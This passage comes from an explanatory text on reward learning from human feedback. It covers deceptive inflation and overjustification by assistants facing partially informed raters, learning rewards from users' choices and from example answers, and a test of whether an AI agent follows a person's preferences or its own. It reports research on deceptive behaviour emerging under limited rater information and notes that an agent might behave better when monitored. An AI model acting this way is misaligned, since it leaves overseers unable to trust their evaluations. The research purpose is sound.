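Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant makes the rater overestimate its work. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where the assistant gives up some real value to stop the rater underestimating its work. Suppose the success message is missing and the rater thinks a quiet installation has only an even chance of having worked. The quiet installation then looks worth 2.5 to her, though it is really worth 5. A long log that proves success takes up her time, which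 reduces the value from 5 to 4, but training still favours the log because 4 is more than 2.5. Lang and colleagues prove that when each situation always looks the same to the rater, a policy that is best under the learned reward but not truly best must show at least one of these faults.

If the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, her errors would average out. These conditions are unrealistic, partly because training changes the assistant's behaviour, so a belief about it that was accurate at the start may soon be out of date.

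A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could allow for them, but some ambiguity about the values of the outcomes might remain. In the installation example, the developer can infer from her choices only the sum of 0.8 times the value of leaving the system alone and 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure. Raising the first value by 1 and lowering the second by 4 would leave this sum, and therefore her choices, unchanged. If the developer also assumes that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one, the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues show that feedback sometimes determines the value of each outcome up to a constant, and sometimes leaves enough ambiguity for the resulting policy to be arbitrarily bad.

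In their proof-of-concept experiments, modelling the rater's beliefs could improve the result. They also cite 2024 studies by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which found that deceptive behaviour emerged when raters had partial information or limited time.

A rater's hidden state can also change between comparisons. Lang and colleagues mention work by Kausik and colleagues (2024), in which a rater's choices depend on something like an emotional state with its own transition probabilities. Such a model includes the dynamics that a single comparison lacks, so the developer would need several comparisons from each rater, in order.

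### People who choose in several steps

The dynamic methods apply directly when feedback consists of a person's own decisions over time, such as whether to accept a suggestion, ask again or give up. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) uses a DDC model to learn a reward from such choices.

Their method first estimates Q by fitting the softmax rule to the recorded choices, without solving the person's problem. It then estimates the reward by regressing the difference between Q and the discounted value of the next state on the current state and action. Finally, it plans a new policy for that reward, penalizing actions that the records barely cover, so the records only have to cover what the best policy would do.

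To identify Q, Li and colleagues assume that one action has a Q-value of zero in every state. This is a strong assumption, although they say it doesn't affect their further analysis. It is reasonable if the action is closing the chatbot and the user gets nothing more from it, but not if the action is asking again, because its value depends on how the conversation has gone.

The main result bounds how far the new policy can fall short of the best one. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records, as it would if the rewards were visible, but it also grows with e^H, where H is the number of steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, one action can be up to H units worse than another, so the person may take it only about once for every e^H times they take the better one. With ten steps, that is once for every 22,000 times. Going from five steps to ten multiplies e^H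 by 148, and the developer would need 22,000 times as many records to make up for it.

Li and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this factor. The factor is a worst case, and real choices may be much less lopsided. But it is a reason to prefer comparisons of whole answers where possible, since a rater can judge an answer she would almost never have produced herself.

### Learning a reward from example answers

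Developers also train language models on answers written by people. The standard method, *supervised fine-tuning*, teaches the model to predict the next token in each answer, which is behavioural cloning. In the University of Minnesota thesis *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, Zeng (2025) instead applies maximum-likelihood IRL to these answers.

This is the single-loop approach from the section on large state spaces, using the model's own answers to the same prompts as the simulated behaviour. It doesn't require raters to compare answers.

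Text suits this method in one respect. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the developer knows the transitions exactly, as on a road network. But each text is a separate state, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so the results depend heavily on how well the neural network generalises.

Zeng tests the method on summaries of online posts and on a collection of conversations, and reports that it is effective. He also combines demonstrations with comparisons. In the tests, he scores the trained models on standard benchmarks and checks how well the learned rewards predict which of two answers is better.

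These measures are useful to a developer, but they can't show that the reward is what the writers were pursuing. With unlimited examples and a fully flexible reward, the method would reproduce the writers' distribution of answers, as supervised fine-tuning would. Any advantage over fine-tuning must therefore come from learning more from limited data, perhaps because training compares the model's mistakes with the human answers. The softmax rule is also less natural here than in the garage, because it treats an answer's frequency as a measure of its quality, and people often write ordinary answers just because they come to mind first.

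### Whose preferences does an agent follow?

The same tools can also be applied to the trained system. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI agent that makes choices for a person and asks whether those choices reflect the person's preferences or the agent's own. He assumes that the agent follows the person's softmax probabilities with a fixed probability α, called its *compliance*, and otherwise follows its own. The record of choices is therefore like one produced by two hidden types, the person and the agent.

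The test relies on a property of the softmax rule. For a single set of preferences, the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same when a third option is added. The ratio generally changes if the data mix two sets of preferences, as with the raters who disagreed about length.

In one of his numerical examples, he fits an agent that books flights for a traveller. Offered a cheap, a medium-priced and an expensive flight, the traveller would choose them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the agent chooses each a third of the time. Offered only the first two, the traveller would choose the cheap flight 60 per cent of the time and the agent 47 per cent. Removing the expensive flight changes the agent's ratio of cheap to medium-priced choices from 1:1 to 7:8, so it can't be following a single set of preferences.

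To find the agent's own preferences, the analyst subtracts the traveller's share from the agent's choices. If α is 1/2, the agent's own preferences give probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the three flights, and 1/3 and 2/3 when there are only two. The ratio of cheap to medium-priced is 1:2 in both cases. A single set of preferences should give a constant ratio, and the ratio is constant only when α is 1/2. The agent therefore complies half the time, and its own ranking of the flights is the reverse of the traveller's.

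If the agent always chooses with the same probabilities as the traveller, the analyst can't tell whether it shares the traveller's preferences or merely complies. Suleymanov points out that a small drop in compliance would do little harm if the agent shares those preferences, but could do a lot if it doesn't.

When the analyst sees only the agent's choices, four options are generally enough to recover the two sets of preferences, but not to tell which set is the person's and which is the agent's. This is the labelling problem from the lemons example. In another of his examples, the agent might comply three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, depending on which set is the person's. He suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, since an agent might behave better when monitored.

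The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any real agent. Its test could also give the wrong result when a person's preferences change. Suppose a traveller wants cheap flights for holidays and convenient ones for work, and an agent faithfully books both. An analyst who doesn't know the purpose of each trip would see two sets of preferences mixed together, and might conclude that the agent was pursuing its own ends part of the time. Recording the purpose of each trip would solve this, just as recording which buses were lemons would have solved the observer's problem in the garage.

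The test also needs a lot of data. In the flight example, the agent's choices between the cheap and medium-priced flights differ by only 3.3 percentage points between the two menus. The analyst would need about 2,250 choices from each menu for this gap to be twice its standard error. An analyst couldn't ask a traveller to choose that often, but can give an AI agent the same menu thousands of times, resetting its memory each time so that earlier choices don't affect later ones.
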